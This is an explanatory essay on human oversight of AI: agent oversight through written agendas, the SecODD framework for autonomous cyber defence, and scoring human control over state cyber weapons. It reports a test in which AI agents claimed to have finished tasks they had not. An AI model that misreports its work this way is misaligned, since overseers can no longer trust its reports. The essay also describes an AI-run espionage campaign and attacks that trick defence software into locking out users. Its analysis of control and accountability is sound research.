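In another version, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April among his top three. She has excellent grades, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad, but the tool leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the tool or his own judgement.

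Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that advice without reasons is either useless or harmful to responsibility. A recommendation that agrees with Herbert changes nothing, and one that disagrees leaves him unable to make a well-founded choice unless his own reasons are conclusive. They therefore want systems to give the reasons that actually produced a recommendation, much as a human expert would, rather than a plausible explanation invented afterwards.

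This dilemma is a little less strict than it looks. Agreement can be useful, because a patient has more reason to trust a diagnosis that two doctors reached independently. Herbert could also settle a disagreement by checking whether he or the tool has been right more often. Baum, Mantel and colleagues accept this, but point out that both may have similar records, and that it is hard to establish which of them was right about a candidate the company never hired.

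Their reason for wanting a person in the loop is also questionable. They argue that April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should be able to blame someone and demand an apology. The developers may have a good excuse if they built the least biased tool possible. Herbert is easier to identify, and the prospect of blame gives him a reason to be careful. But a company could use the same argument to turn him into a crumple zone. The demand for explanations protects him somewhat, because on this account a company that hides the tool's reasons from him cannot fairly blame him for the tool's bias. It protects him less if the company gives him a full explanation but too little time to read it, such as ten seconds.

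Article 14 does not go this far. It requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools "available", but does not explicitly require a system to give reasons for each recommendation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues would also make exceptions, accepting full automation when the stakes are very low, as with film recommendations, or when there is too little time to hand over a decision with an explanation. If self-driving cars proved much safer than human drivers, for instance, it might be right to let them drive even though nobody would be directly responsible for some of their crashes. Cyber defence at machine speed raises a similar question. The researchers would not extend the exception to lethal autonomous weapons, because they consider the stakes too high.

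### Writing the rules in advance

Explaining each action is of little use when an AI agent takes dozens an hour. For such agents, Baum, Kiener and colleagues recommend anticipatory oversight, as in the earlier example of the professor whose agent handles correspondence. The professor's written instructions, which they call a "normative agenda", set out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision to a person.

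Their example shows how an overseer who checks actions one at a time can miss a pattern. Over a week, the agent declines many meeting requests, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Most of the refusals fall on students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor might approve every refusal but would object to the pattern. By comparing the week's log with the agenda, the professor could discover the problem and add to the agenda that supervising students takes priority.

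Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that this arrangement is compatible with Article 14. For it to work, the agent must be able to follow reasons that allow exceptions, the professor must be able to compare its behaviour with the agenda, and any revision must take effect quickly. The provider would have to build a system with these features, and under Article 26 the deployer would probably have to write the agenda. It is unclear whether writing it could modify the system so substantially that the law would treat the deployer as a provider.

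The agenda also helps determine who should answer for a failure. If the professor never mentioned students, the professor should answer for the refusals. If the agenda gave students priority and the system failed to act on it, the provider should answer for them. A log could help distinguish these cases, but it couldn't show whether the agenda was good enough, because that depends on what a professor owes students.

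Writing agendas and inspecting logs takes time, and an employer's policies may limit what the overseer can write. Baum, Kiener and colleagues concede that the work could become a ritual that satisfies regulators but changes nothing. They offer no experiment to show that people would do it better than they check single recommendations, and they leave open how many logs a person can inspect before losing vigilance.

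Current agents may not be able to support this kind of oversight. Baum, Kiener and colleagues cite a live test that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported tasks as complete when they weren't. A professor who trusted such reports would learn nothing from them. They conclude that if anticipatory oversight is necessary and a high-risk agent cannot support it, people should not use that agent until it can. They leave open whether using it would also break the law. Under Article 14, the required oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so regulators and courts would have to decide case by case.

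## Letting software isolate computers on its own: the SecODD framework

A professor who finds an unfair pattern in a week of messages can still apologise to the students and amend the agenda. Security teams that write rules for software have less time, because an intruder may take over a network within minutes. They consider letting the software contain an attack, often before anyone has fully investigated it. Microsoft's security software, for example, can suspend a user's account or isolate a computer by blocking most of its network traffic. The computer stays connected to security services, so staff can still examine it.

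Suppose the company in the server case lets the tool disconnect the order server by itself. The analyst no longer has to make a hurried decision at three in the morning, but someone has to decide beforehand whether the tool should have this power and who will be responsible for its mistakes.

### Speed and reversibility

The main reason to delegate is that attacks can move faster than people can approve a response. An intruder usually breaks into one computer and then moves on to others. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, this move takes 48 minutes on average, while traditional security teams take hours or days to respond. Automated attacks can be much faster. In one test SANS mentions, a program gained full privileges on a system in about 60 seconds. Attackers also need less time to prepare than before. According to an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, the average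 time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026.

*BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on autonomous cyber defence, reports that defenders use software to detect suspicious activity and carry out scripted responses, but analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy. Attackers' methods have changed faster. The paper cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets and people intervened at only four to six points.

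Hiring more analysts would be of limited help, since SANS calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 of them. The Cipher Brief argues that approvals without real checking slow the response without making it safer.

Even with these figures, a person could sometimes approve an isolation in time. Forty-eight minutes is long enough to get approval by phone, and few of the 4,500 alerts would ever lead to an isolation. In the attack on QNET described earlier, software isolated a computer in 128 seconds, but according to Microsoft's timeline, 102 of those seconds passed before the software had decided what to do. If an analyst had then taken a minute to approve the isolation, the total would have been about three minutes. Microsoft suggests that human delay could have let the attacker steal credentials, which is plausible if the delay lasts all night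 but much less certain if it lasts one minute.

The other reason to delegate is that a mistaken isolation is easier to repair than a successful attack, since staff can reconnect a computer but cannot recall stolen patient records. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an AI security agent, therefore lets the agent take only reversible actions by itself, such as ending a user's session. A person must authorise wiping data or destroying a credential. The agent must also write a script to undo each action, and must first test the action on a simulated copy of the network. The test might show that the action would cut off the only working server of an essential type.

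An undo script restores the computer, but it can't make up for what people lost while the computer was offline, such as the clinic's urgent delivery.

### False alarms, provoked defences and lost skills

Microsoft says its software acts to contain devices and accounts only when it is at least 99% confident, meaning that at least 99 in 100 detections are correct on real production data. A thousand containment actions would then include up to ten mistakes. This is impressive if it holds, but it is an average over many customers, and a company with unusual routines, such as a backup job that rewrites thousands of files at night, might see more mistakes.

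Few organisations would notice a high rate of false positives. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on 536 security and IT professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. Of the practitioners, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Only 17% formally tracked the rate of false positives.

Much of the harm from a false alarm may fall on people who didn't choose the software or its settings. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, warns that unmonitored automation can lock out legitimate users and do far more damage than the original problem. In a hospital, those users include doctors who need test results.

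Attackers may also cause false alarms deliberately. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes a technique in which an attacker imitates the signs of a serious attack so that the defence disables the organisation's own access. According to a summary of press coverage on daily.dev, the researcher tricked Microsoft's software into disabling every account in a company directory, including the administrators' accounts. Microsoft advises keeping the automation and adjusting it for different groups of devices. A company can learn little from a detector's record against ordinary attackers, such as the 99% figure, about how it will perform against someone who is trying to set it off.

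Delegation may also erode the skills of the people who are supposed to correct the software. One respondent in Bromiley's survey compared AI to a "digital intern" whose work the team checks, and feared that a team that stopped practising would lack the skills to cope when the AI failed. This is only one person's comment, but an analyst who has not isolated a computer for two years will probably be slower to notice when the software isolates the wrong one.

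### How far organisations had gone by 2026

Most organisations still required approval. *Chapter 3* of a 2026 survey report by the security company Darktrace found that 14% of security professionals let AI take some corrective actions independently, 70% let it act with human approval, and 13% let it only make recommendations. Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 people in 14 countries.

Other surveys give higher figures. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a survey by the company Kai in which 32% of organisations allowed automated remediation without approval. That survey dealt largely with repairing known weaknesses, which may explain some of the difference. In Bromiley's survey, 39% used AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those using AI described their deployment as fully autonomous. 37% trusted AI to make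 incident response decisions without human involvement, and 30% trusted it to confirm on its own that a threat was real, which is the step that would have saved the order server.

The products were changing quickly. In May 2026, Microsoft began previewing automatic isolation for employees' workstations, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. The isolation ends by itself after a set time. In August, Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026) reported that SentinelOne's software could investigate an alert, reach a verdict and carry out the response. Customers decide where it acts alone and where it must wait for a person.

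### When to act without waiting

A simple rule can help customers to make that decision. Let p be the probability that an attack is real. The software should act without approval if

p × (loss from waiting) > (1 − p) × (loss from a mistaken isolation)

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose p is 0.8, waiting for a person during a real attack would cost €0.5 million, and a mistaken isolation would cost €1 million. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 = €0.4 million from waiting and 0.2 × 1 = €0.2 million from acting, so the software should act. If a hospital depends on the server, a mistake might cost €3 million. The expected loss from acting then rises to 0.2 × 3 = €0.6 million, so the software should wait, although the evidence of an attack is the same.

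Acting is right when p is above 0.67 in the first case and above 0.86 in the hospital's case. The company can also change the result by hiring a second analyst. If faster responses meant that waiting cost only €0.2 million, the expected loss from waiting would fall to €0.16 million, and the software should wait even in the first case. The rule assumes that the analyst would decide correctly. If a tired analyst would approve isolation on a false alarm anyway, there is less to gain from waiting.

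The rule's result depends on who sets the loss figures and whose losses they include. Suppose the company would bear €1 million of the €3 million and the hospital and its patients the rest. Under the rule, the company should let the software act if it counts only its own share, but wait if it counts everyone's. Designers of these systems include such trade-offs. *AgentSOC* (2026), for example, ranks responses by a score that combines containment of the attack, business impact and the cost of carrying them out. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) would test whether an AI agent can justify its choice by the effects on data security, availability and business continuity. Neither list separately mentions people outside the organisation, so patients would count only if someone included them under another heading.

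A vendor can also make this trade-off for its customers. Requiring p to be at least 0.99 for every action would suit an organisation for which a mistaken isolation was 99 times as harmful as waiting. A small shop might prefer a lower threshold and a hospital a higher one. Microsoft lets customers exclude particular accounts and devices but advises against it because it can weaken their protection, so a hospital that exempts a critical system has to go against Microsoft's advice.

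The rule treats the two losses alike, even though an attacker would cause one and the company's own software the other. Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to protect them. That difference matters less here because a hospital's supplier has usually promised to protect patients' data, and waiting would break that promise. But a supplier could reasonably decide to give its own mistakes more weight than their financial cost.

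### How SecODD limits the software

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, October 2026) proposes a way to settle such choices before an attack. Its central idea comes from the regulation of self-driving cars, where a car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as dry motorways by day. The framework defines a similar domain for security software as the permitted combinations of affected asset, time, data sensitivity and response.

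In the SecODD framework's example, the software may isolate computers that are not in live use, but two people must approve any action against a service that customers rely on. If information about planned changes to the network is missing or out of date, the software may only make recommendations. Under these rules, the tool in the server case could not have disconnected the order server by itself.

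The domain can expand temporarily in an emergency. If there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the relevant systems are trustworthy, the software may be allowed to isolate a live system that it normally couldn't touch. This makes sense, but attackers who can imitate ransomware could use it to widen the software's powers, although the demand for recent proof makes that harder.

Within the domain, the software is always in one of four control states:

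| State | What the software may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action | Approve or reject it |
| Reversible automated | Take actions that staff can undo within a set time, such as isolating one computer | Override or undo the action |
| High-impact automated | Take more serious actions, such as freezing an account that a critical program needs | Authorise such actions in advance and review them afterwards |
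| Halt | Almost nothing | Take over |

Kang and colleagues also want organisations to measure the probability that a qualified person could override the software within a time limit. They would estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override works and who is on call. For example, if staff responded in time in 90 of 100 surprise drills, the probability would be about 0.9. Many organisations would have no existing measurements to build on. BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* summarises a 2026 ISACA poll of over 3,400 professionals, 56% of whom did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident.

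Measuring this probability is better than just declaring that a human is in charge, but the result depends on the time limit. The same night shift might have a probability of 0.9 with a limit of ten minutes and 0.2 with a limit of one minute. Engineers can measure both, but choosing a limit requires someone to judge how long an outage the people who depend on the system should have to accept.

### Who has which duties

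SecODD also lists each party's role, authority, duties and evidence. A shortened version of Kang and colleagues' table looks like this:

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the software, with its security supervisor | Halt the software or suspend its powers | Define the domain, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides | Versions of the domain, approval logs, records of drills |
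| Vendor | Issue urgent updates, withdraw faulty response scripts | Test the software and disclose its limits | Test reports, records of versions |
| Outside monitoring company | Hold back actions that await approval, report incidents | Watch the network as agreed, preserve data, help investigators | Escalation logs, incident reports |

The table lists each party's authority next to its duties, so anyone can check whether a party has a duty it lacks the power to perform. But the organisation and its supervisor share a single row. After a false alarm, the board could blame the supervisor for not rehearsing the override, and the supervisor could blame the board for not paying for the drills. The table would need separate rows for them to prevent the supervisor from becoming a moral crumple zone.

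Kang and colleagues then list seven conditions that show due care. An organisation meets the standard only if it satisfies all of them:

1. It has declared the software's domain and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within a set time.
3. Independent testers have simulated attacks on the software and watched it run without the power to act.
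4. It keeps tamper-evident logs.
5. It installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff can override the software in several ways, and regularly rehearse doing so.
7. It reports incidents to the relevant authority within 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

They call this a "safe harbor", a legal term for conditions that protect people from liability, but they do not propose legal immunity for meeting them. An auditor could check most of the conditions, but none of them determines how wide the domain should be. A company could therefore declare a domain that included every server at every hour, test the software thoroughly within it and keep perfect logs. A regulator could object only by relying on its own view of what the software should be allowed to do.

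### The accountability formula

After an incident, Kang and colleagues score how strongly an action points to the accountability of the organisation using the software. In simplified notation, their formula is

L = αD + β(1 − P) + γC

D is 1 if the action was outside the domain and 0 if it was inside. P is the probability that a qualified person could have intervened in time. C is 1 if the organisation failed a due-care condition and 0 otherwise. Kang and colleagues describe the weights α, β and γ as set by policy, so they are not measurements.

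The weights can determine which of two actions looks worse. Suppose one action was outside the domain with a 0.9 chance of timely intervention, and another was inside the domain with a chance of only 0.2. The organisation met every due-care condition in both cases, so the last term is 0.

| Action | Score with α = 1, β = 1 | Score with α = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain, P = 0.9 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
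| Inside the domain, P = 0.2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |

With equal weights, the action outside the domain scores higher, but halving α, the weight on leaving the domain, makes the action inside it score higher. The ranking changes when α is 0.7 times β, because the two probabilities of intervention differ by 0.7. Someone who thinks exceeding one's authority is the graver fault will choose a high α, while someone who cares more about whether a person could have stopped the harm will choose a high β.

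Kang and colleagues accept that the weights need calibrating for each sector, using data from trials, drills and real incidents. Such data could show that actions outside the domain cause twice as much disruption as actions that nobody could have stopped. But that would justify making α twice β only if accountability should rise in proportion to disruption. A board might think accountability should depend on recklessness instead.

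The formula also ignores how much harm an action did. Isolating a spare laptop an hour outside the permitted window adds the same α as locking every doctor out of a hospital's records. An organisation can also avoid α by declaring a very wide domain. These faults are less serious because Kang and colleagues say that L is meant to guide an inquiry through the evidence, not to calculate damages, but they would matter a great deal if an insurer or a regulator began ranking companies by their scores.

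### Two invented failures

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two scenarios. In the first, which closely resembles the server case, a security agent detects a program renaming large numbers of files on an important server and classifies it as ransomware. The agent isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that the service needs. The renaming was part of an approved migration, so customers lose the service unnecessarily.

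An audit finds that the logs were nearly complete, that staff could have intervened in time and that the recovery plan worked. The action fails only one check. It was outside the domain because the company had not told the software about the migration. Kang and colleagues assign the main failure to the company, but also fault the vendor's testing and the infrastructure provider's delivery of logs. They recommend that the software give advice rather than act when it lacks information about planned changes, and that it need two independent signs of ransomware before it acts.

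The verdict depends on a debatable classification. Kang and colleagues treat the agent's response as reversible, but it included freezing an account on an important server, which they give as an example of a high-impact action. They require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect customers. If an auditor classified the response as high-impact, it would also fail the check on human oversight, unless two people had approved it.

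In the second scenario, maintenance leaves a system's clocks slightly wrong. Time-based login codes stop working, and a security agent misclassifies the failed logins as an attack on passwords. It cancels the whole organisation's credentials, and people hear about it only afterwards. The action fails the checks on both the domain and human oversight. Kang and colleagues would remove the agent's power to cancel everyone's credentials and have it use milder measures, such as limiting login attempts.

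This scenario also shows why being able to undo an action may be less useful than it seems, because locked-out staff cannot use their ordinary accounts to restore everyone else's. SecODD calls for at least two independent ways to halt the software and records of emergency access.

The two scenarios show that SecODD can separate failures that a general complaint about "the AI" would combine. The scenarios are not evidence that the framework works in practice, because Kang and colleagues made up the facts and applied their own rules to them. They call the evaluation analytic, and they have not shown that companies using the framework would have fewer outages or that two auditors would reach the same verdict.

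### Moving accountability to the design stage

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) proposes that when nobody approves an isolation at the time, the people who designed the system and set its limits should answer for it. The proposal is for power grids and other critical infrastructure, where safe operation can require action faster than people can judge or authorise it. The paper calls this a "governance latency gap". For example, a grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while the official procedures take minutes or longer.

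Under SecODD, operators would define in advance what the software may do, what it must never touch, how long it may act without renewed permission and what it should do if its sensors fail. For instance, they might allow it to block suspicious traffic but not to change the settings of the relays that protect the grid. The software would have to request authorisation or reduce its own powers if its confidence was too low, if too much time had passed, or if the risk or the effect on outsiders was too great.

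The proposal has a clear advantage over blaming whoever was on duty, because the people who set the limits have time to think, can consult engineers and the people affected, and can refuse to switch the software on. They therefore meet the conditions of control and knowledge much better than a tired analyst does. Like Himmelreich's commander, they can control the risk of an error even if they cannot predict a particular one. The Cipher Brief likewise argues that when operators cannot check a machine's decisions, more of the responsibility falls on those who developed, tested and authorised it.

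But many people take part in the design stage. Yazdinejad and colleagues themselves describe accountability as distributed among designers, deployers, vendors and operators. In the server case, the vendor chose how confident the tool must be before isolating a computer, the head of IT might have switched on automatic isolation, and the engineer scheduled the backup job without telling the security team. A record of who set each limit would help, as would a list of duties like SecODD's, but somebody would still have to decide whose duty it was to consider backup jobs.

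The proposed thresholds also conflict with the reason for having them. Yazdinejad and colleagues say that isolating a substation might disrupt neighbouring systems, even across a border. They also say that the software must escalate when its actions affect other organisations. In their central example, then, the software might have to wait for a person or limit itself to weaker measures, although it had only milliseconds to prevent a cascading failure. The designers could avoid this by setting a high threshold for effects on outsiders, which means accepting more harm to the neighbours in order to protect their own grid. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest that operators and regulators set such levels. They would also have grid operators agree in advance with their neighbours on acceptable actions, which would give at least some of the people at risk a say. (Disputes between states raise further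 problems.)

Yazdinejad and colleagues go too far when they say that accountability cannot be managed at the moment of action. This may be true of a relay that must trip in milliseconds, but an intruder who needs 48 minutes to reach a second computer leaves time for a person to decide. They acknowledge that fully agentic defence is still mostly conceptual or at an early stage, and that automation in real power grids remains under tight human control. Their case study is a stylised scenario, so it can't show how often there is too little time for human approval.

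People also make some decisions after the design is finished. Under SecODD, a person must renew the software's permission to act after a set time, and whoever renews it makes a new decision with new information. If the tool disconnected the order server by mistake on Monday, the designers might answer for the outage. But the head of IT would have much more to explain if they left the tool's settings unchanged and it made the same mistake on Tuesday.

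## Scoring human control over state cyber weapons

SecODD limits software that an organisation runs on its own network. States also release software into other people's networks, where they may be unable to stop it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm that attacked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and was discovered in 2010. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that the worm needed human help to get into the plant's computers, but then manipulated data there without further instructions.

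Governments and campaigners worried about autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many endorsed the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Philosophers have since developed one, and in 2026 a group of researchers tried to turn it into a numerical score.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the standard account. It starts from the theory of the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The paper treats an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and derives two conditions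 for controlling it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies shows how this can fail. It seemed perfect, but it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A cyber weapon could make a similar mistake if it recognised a military network by a brand of controller that a nearby hospital also used.

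The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because each group has only half of the required understanding.

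On this account, people can exercise control through earlier planning, so nobody has to press a button for each attack. An attack under human control can still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for control and is therefore plainly to blame.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the tracking condition is partly normative, because someone must decide whose reasons are relevant, and which reasons. Engineers could test whether a worm leaves hospitals alone, but not whether it should also spare a power station that supplies both a hospital and an air base.

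### Five dimensions and a threshold

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a score between 0 and 1 for how well a state controls such a weapon. They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that a state authorises and that then selects its own targets and actions, without a person approving each attack in real time. The score is a weighted average of five dimensions:

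| Dimension | Weight | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | Nobody has documented how the system behaves | Documentation covers all the conditions of its use |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state cannot tell what it will target | The state can list every possible target in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | An operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | Actions are irreversible once visible | There are hours or more to intervene |
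| Audit | 0.10 | No log survives | An outside body can review a log of every action |

Nayak and colleagues give Stuxnet 0.60 for Understand, 0.55 for Predict, 0.29 for Override, 0.35 for Time and 0.30 for Audit. Its total is therefore

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.44

To decide what total is high enough, they describe a system that barely satisfies two principles of the law of war, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage.

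Nayak and colleagues convert distinction into a minimum score of p on every dimension except Override, where p is the probability that the weapon's most civilian-looking target really is civilian. They convert proportionality into a minimum Override score of 1 − 1/R, where R is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. If w is the weight on Override, the barely acceptable system has a total of

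(1 − w)p + w(1 − 1/R)

They set w at 0.30 and R at 15. If p is 0.85, the threshold is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 14/15 = 0.875. If the target is certainly civilian, p is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.98.

### Eleven operations and one invented system

Nayak and colleagues applied the score to eleven operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, and to one system they made up:

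| Operation | Target or effect | Override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Long-term access to American infrastructure | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Stuxnet (2010) | Iranian centrifuges | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Industroyer (2016) | One-hour blackout in Kyiv | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Olympic Destroyer (2018) | Computers at the Winter Olympics | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| AcidRain (2022) | Satellite modems across Europe | 0.19 | 0.24 |
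| WhisperGate (2022) | Ukrainian organisations | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| NotPetya (2017) | About $10 billion of damage in 65 countries | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Shamoon (2012) | Saudi Aramco's computers | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Triton (2017) | Safety systems at a Saudi petrochemical plant | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| WannaCry (2017) | Over 200,000 computers, including British hospitals' | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Industroyer2 (2022) | Attempted attack on Ukraine's grid | 0.18 | 0.19 |
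| Hypothetical defensive system | None | 0.95 | 0.91 |

All eleven real operations fall below the threshold whenever p is above 0.54. The hypothetical system defends a state's networks and may not disrupt or destroy anything outside them. It has a public legal review, a kill switch, and logs that legislators inspect. It passes at a threshold of 0.875 but fails at 0.98. Nayak and colleagues had to invent it because an analyst still authorised each action in every government-disclosed defensive system they found.

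Nayak and colleagues require a weapon to reach the minimum on each dimension as well as in total, because an average can hide a serious weakness. A weapon that scored 0.60 on Override and 1 on everything else would pass on its total of 0.88 alone, although operators might be unable to stop it when it mattered.

The separate check solves the problem but has two consequences that Nayak and colleagues don't draw out. The hypothetical system scores only 0.85 on Predict, so it fails the separate check once p exceeds 0.85, the value in their main example, although they say it passes for any p up to 0.90. The separate check also makes the weights irrelevant to whether a weapon passes, because any weapon that reaches all five minimums will also have a high enough average. The result then depends on how they chose the minimums and assigned the scores.

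### Where the numbers come from

Nayak and colleagues describe the weights and the value of R as illustrative. The law of war forbids "excessive" harm without stating a ratio, and no court has adopted an R of 15. Changing R has little effect on the threshold. With p at 0.85, the threshold is 0.835 when R is 5 and 0.889 when R is 50.

It is harder to see why R should determine how good an abort switch must be. A commander who requires fifteen times as much advantage as harm is judging which attacks are worth making. It doesn't follow that an operator's ability to stop an attack must score 14/15.

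The use of p is also questionable. A probability of 0.85 that a target is civilian and a score of 0.85 for documentation measure different things, and there is no obvious reason why one should set the minimum for the other. The formula even gives the wrong answer when the target is certainly a civilian hospital. A weapon that scores 1 on every dimension still passes, because 1 is above 0.98, but the principle of distinction forbids deliberately attacking such a hospital, however well people control the weapon.

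The scores come from public reports about secret operations. Where the reports don't cover a dimension, Nayak and colleagues use the lower score. This favours their finding that real operations score badly, although they call it a bias against that finding. A state with an excellent but secret abort switch, for example, would get a low score for Override. Some scores also seem to conflict with the criteria. NotPetya had no built-in way to abort, which suggests an Override score close to 0, but it received 0.29, the same as Stuxnet.

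As a partial check, Nayak and colleagues had three copies of a language model score all twelve cases from the criteria and one-line summaries. The copies' scores were close to each other, which the researchers take as a sign that the criteria determine the scores. But copies of the same model would probably agree anyway, and their scores for the real operations differed from the researchers' by an average of 0.20. No real operation scored above 0.37. The hypothetical system scored between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed. Nayak and colleagues accept that this leaves open whether any usable system could pass.

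The score also omits part of what it is supposed to measure. Audit is presented as a version of the tracing condition, but a log can exist without anyone feeling responsible for what it records. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers and commanders could have perfect documentation, a full list of targets, a working switch, plenty of time and complete logs. The weapon would score 1, and each group could still believe the other was responsible.

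### Which operations were autonomous

The definition of an autonomous weapon also affects the results. Nayak and colleagues exclude the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid because people directed them. They also exclude the Colonial Pipeline attack because criminals, not a state, carried it out. They present these exclusions as evidence that the framework can distinguish between cases.

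On the same grounds, Nayak and colleagues should probably have excluded Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. The American government advisory they cite describes intruders who used stolen passwords and the victims' own administrative tools, which suggests that people were typing the commands. An intruder who logs in once a month is still a person choosing what to do, even if, as they argue, "no operator reviews a target set continuously for five years".

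Stuxnet fits the definition better, though its designers had largely chosen its targets before they released it. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. On this view, a system is more autonomous the less its operators can foresee what it will do. Anyone listing autonomous weapons must therefore decide how unpredictable a system has to be to count.

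Even without Volt Typhoon, the totals would be low, with Stuxnet's 0.44 the highest. Scoring SolarWinds would be a useful comparison because people directed that operation throughout. If it also received a low total, the score might be measuring how secretive states are rather than how much control they have.

### States and individuals

A state can be responsible for an attack regardless of the score. The Articles on State Responsibility, which a United Nations commission of lawyers completed in 2001, treat the conduct of a state's organs as the conduct of the state. As Nayak and colleagues explain, if a military cyber command releases a worm, the state is responsible for what the worm does, whether a person or a program chose each target.

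The test is harder to meet when a state works through an outside group, such as a gang of hackers. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the specific operation. Financing and equipping the group, or even selecting its targets, was not enough. Whether the group used autonomous software makes no difference here either.

Victims still have to prove which state was behind an attack and that the attack broke international law. Proving the second can be difficult because legal experts disagree about whether disabling computers without physical damage counts as an attack under the law of war. Even strong evidence may not be enough. American prosecutors identified Russian military intelligence as the source of NotPetya, yet no state has been held accountable for the damage. The victims mainly lacked a court that could enforce the rules,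 which a better measure of human control would not have provided.

Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty that would make states responsible for harm their autonomous weapons cause while acting within authorised limits. A state could escape responsibility if its weapon had scored above the threshold when deployed and the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. This could leave victims worse off, because under the existing articles a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. Since a high score could form part of a state's defence, the state would have a strong interest in who did the scoring.

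Individual guilt is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge. The Nuremberg judges insisted that such crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities", and that enforcing the law meant punishing individuals. This is difficult when many people build a system that then behaves in ways none of them intended, as Taddeo and Sutcliffe (2025) discuss in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an interview about a book on military AI. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that moral responsibility cannot be attributed where there was no intention.

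People can be to blame for recklessness. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over attacks that included NotPetya. The officers did not have to choose each victim to be at fault for releasing a worm that would spread to strangers. Blame is harder to assign when a weapon's makers tested it carefully and it disables a hospital anyway. The law on command responsibility may not help, because it punishes commanders for failing to prevent crimes by the people under them, and software can't commit a crime. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which nobody would go to prison but the state would have to pay for such harm even if no individual was guilty, much as a manufacturer does under strict liability.

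### Legislatures and machine-speed conflict

Even if a state answers to other states for its cyber weapons, its own citizens may have had no say in releasing them. In many democracies the legislature has a role in decisions to use military force, but the government may respond to a sudden attack without consulting it. Cyber operations weaken the legislature's role further because they are small and secret and need little public support. Legislators often find out about them afterwards.

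Deeks argues that autonomous systems could make this worse. If a defensive program detects an intrusion and strikes back automatically, and the other state's program responds, the two states could come close to war before any legislator knew there was a dispute. America's National Security Agency reportedly developed, or tried to develop, a system that would launch such counterattacks. These systems could also shift power within a government. A foreign ministry would normally advise on whether to retaliate, but it could not do so if the exchange were already over, so the decision would effectively belong to the defence officials who configured the software.

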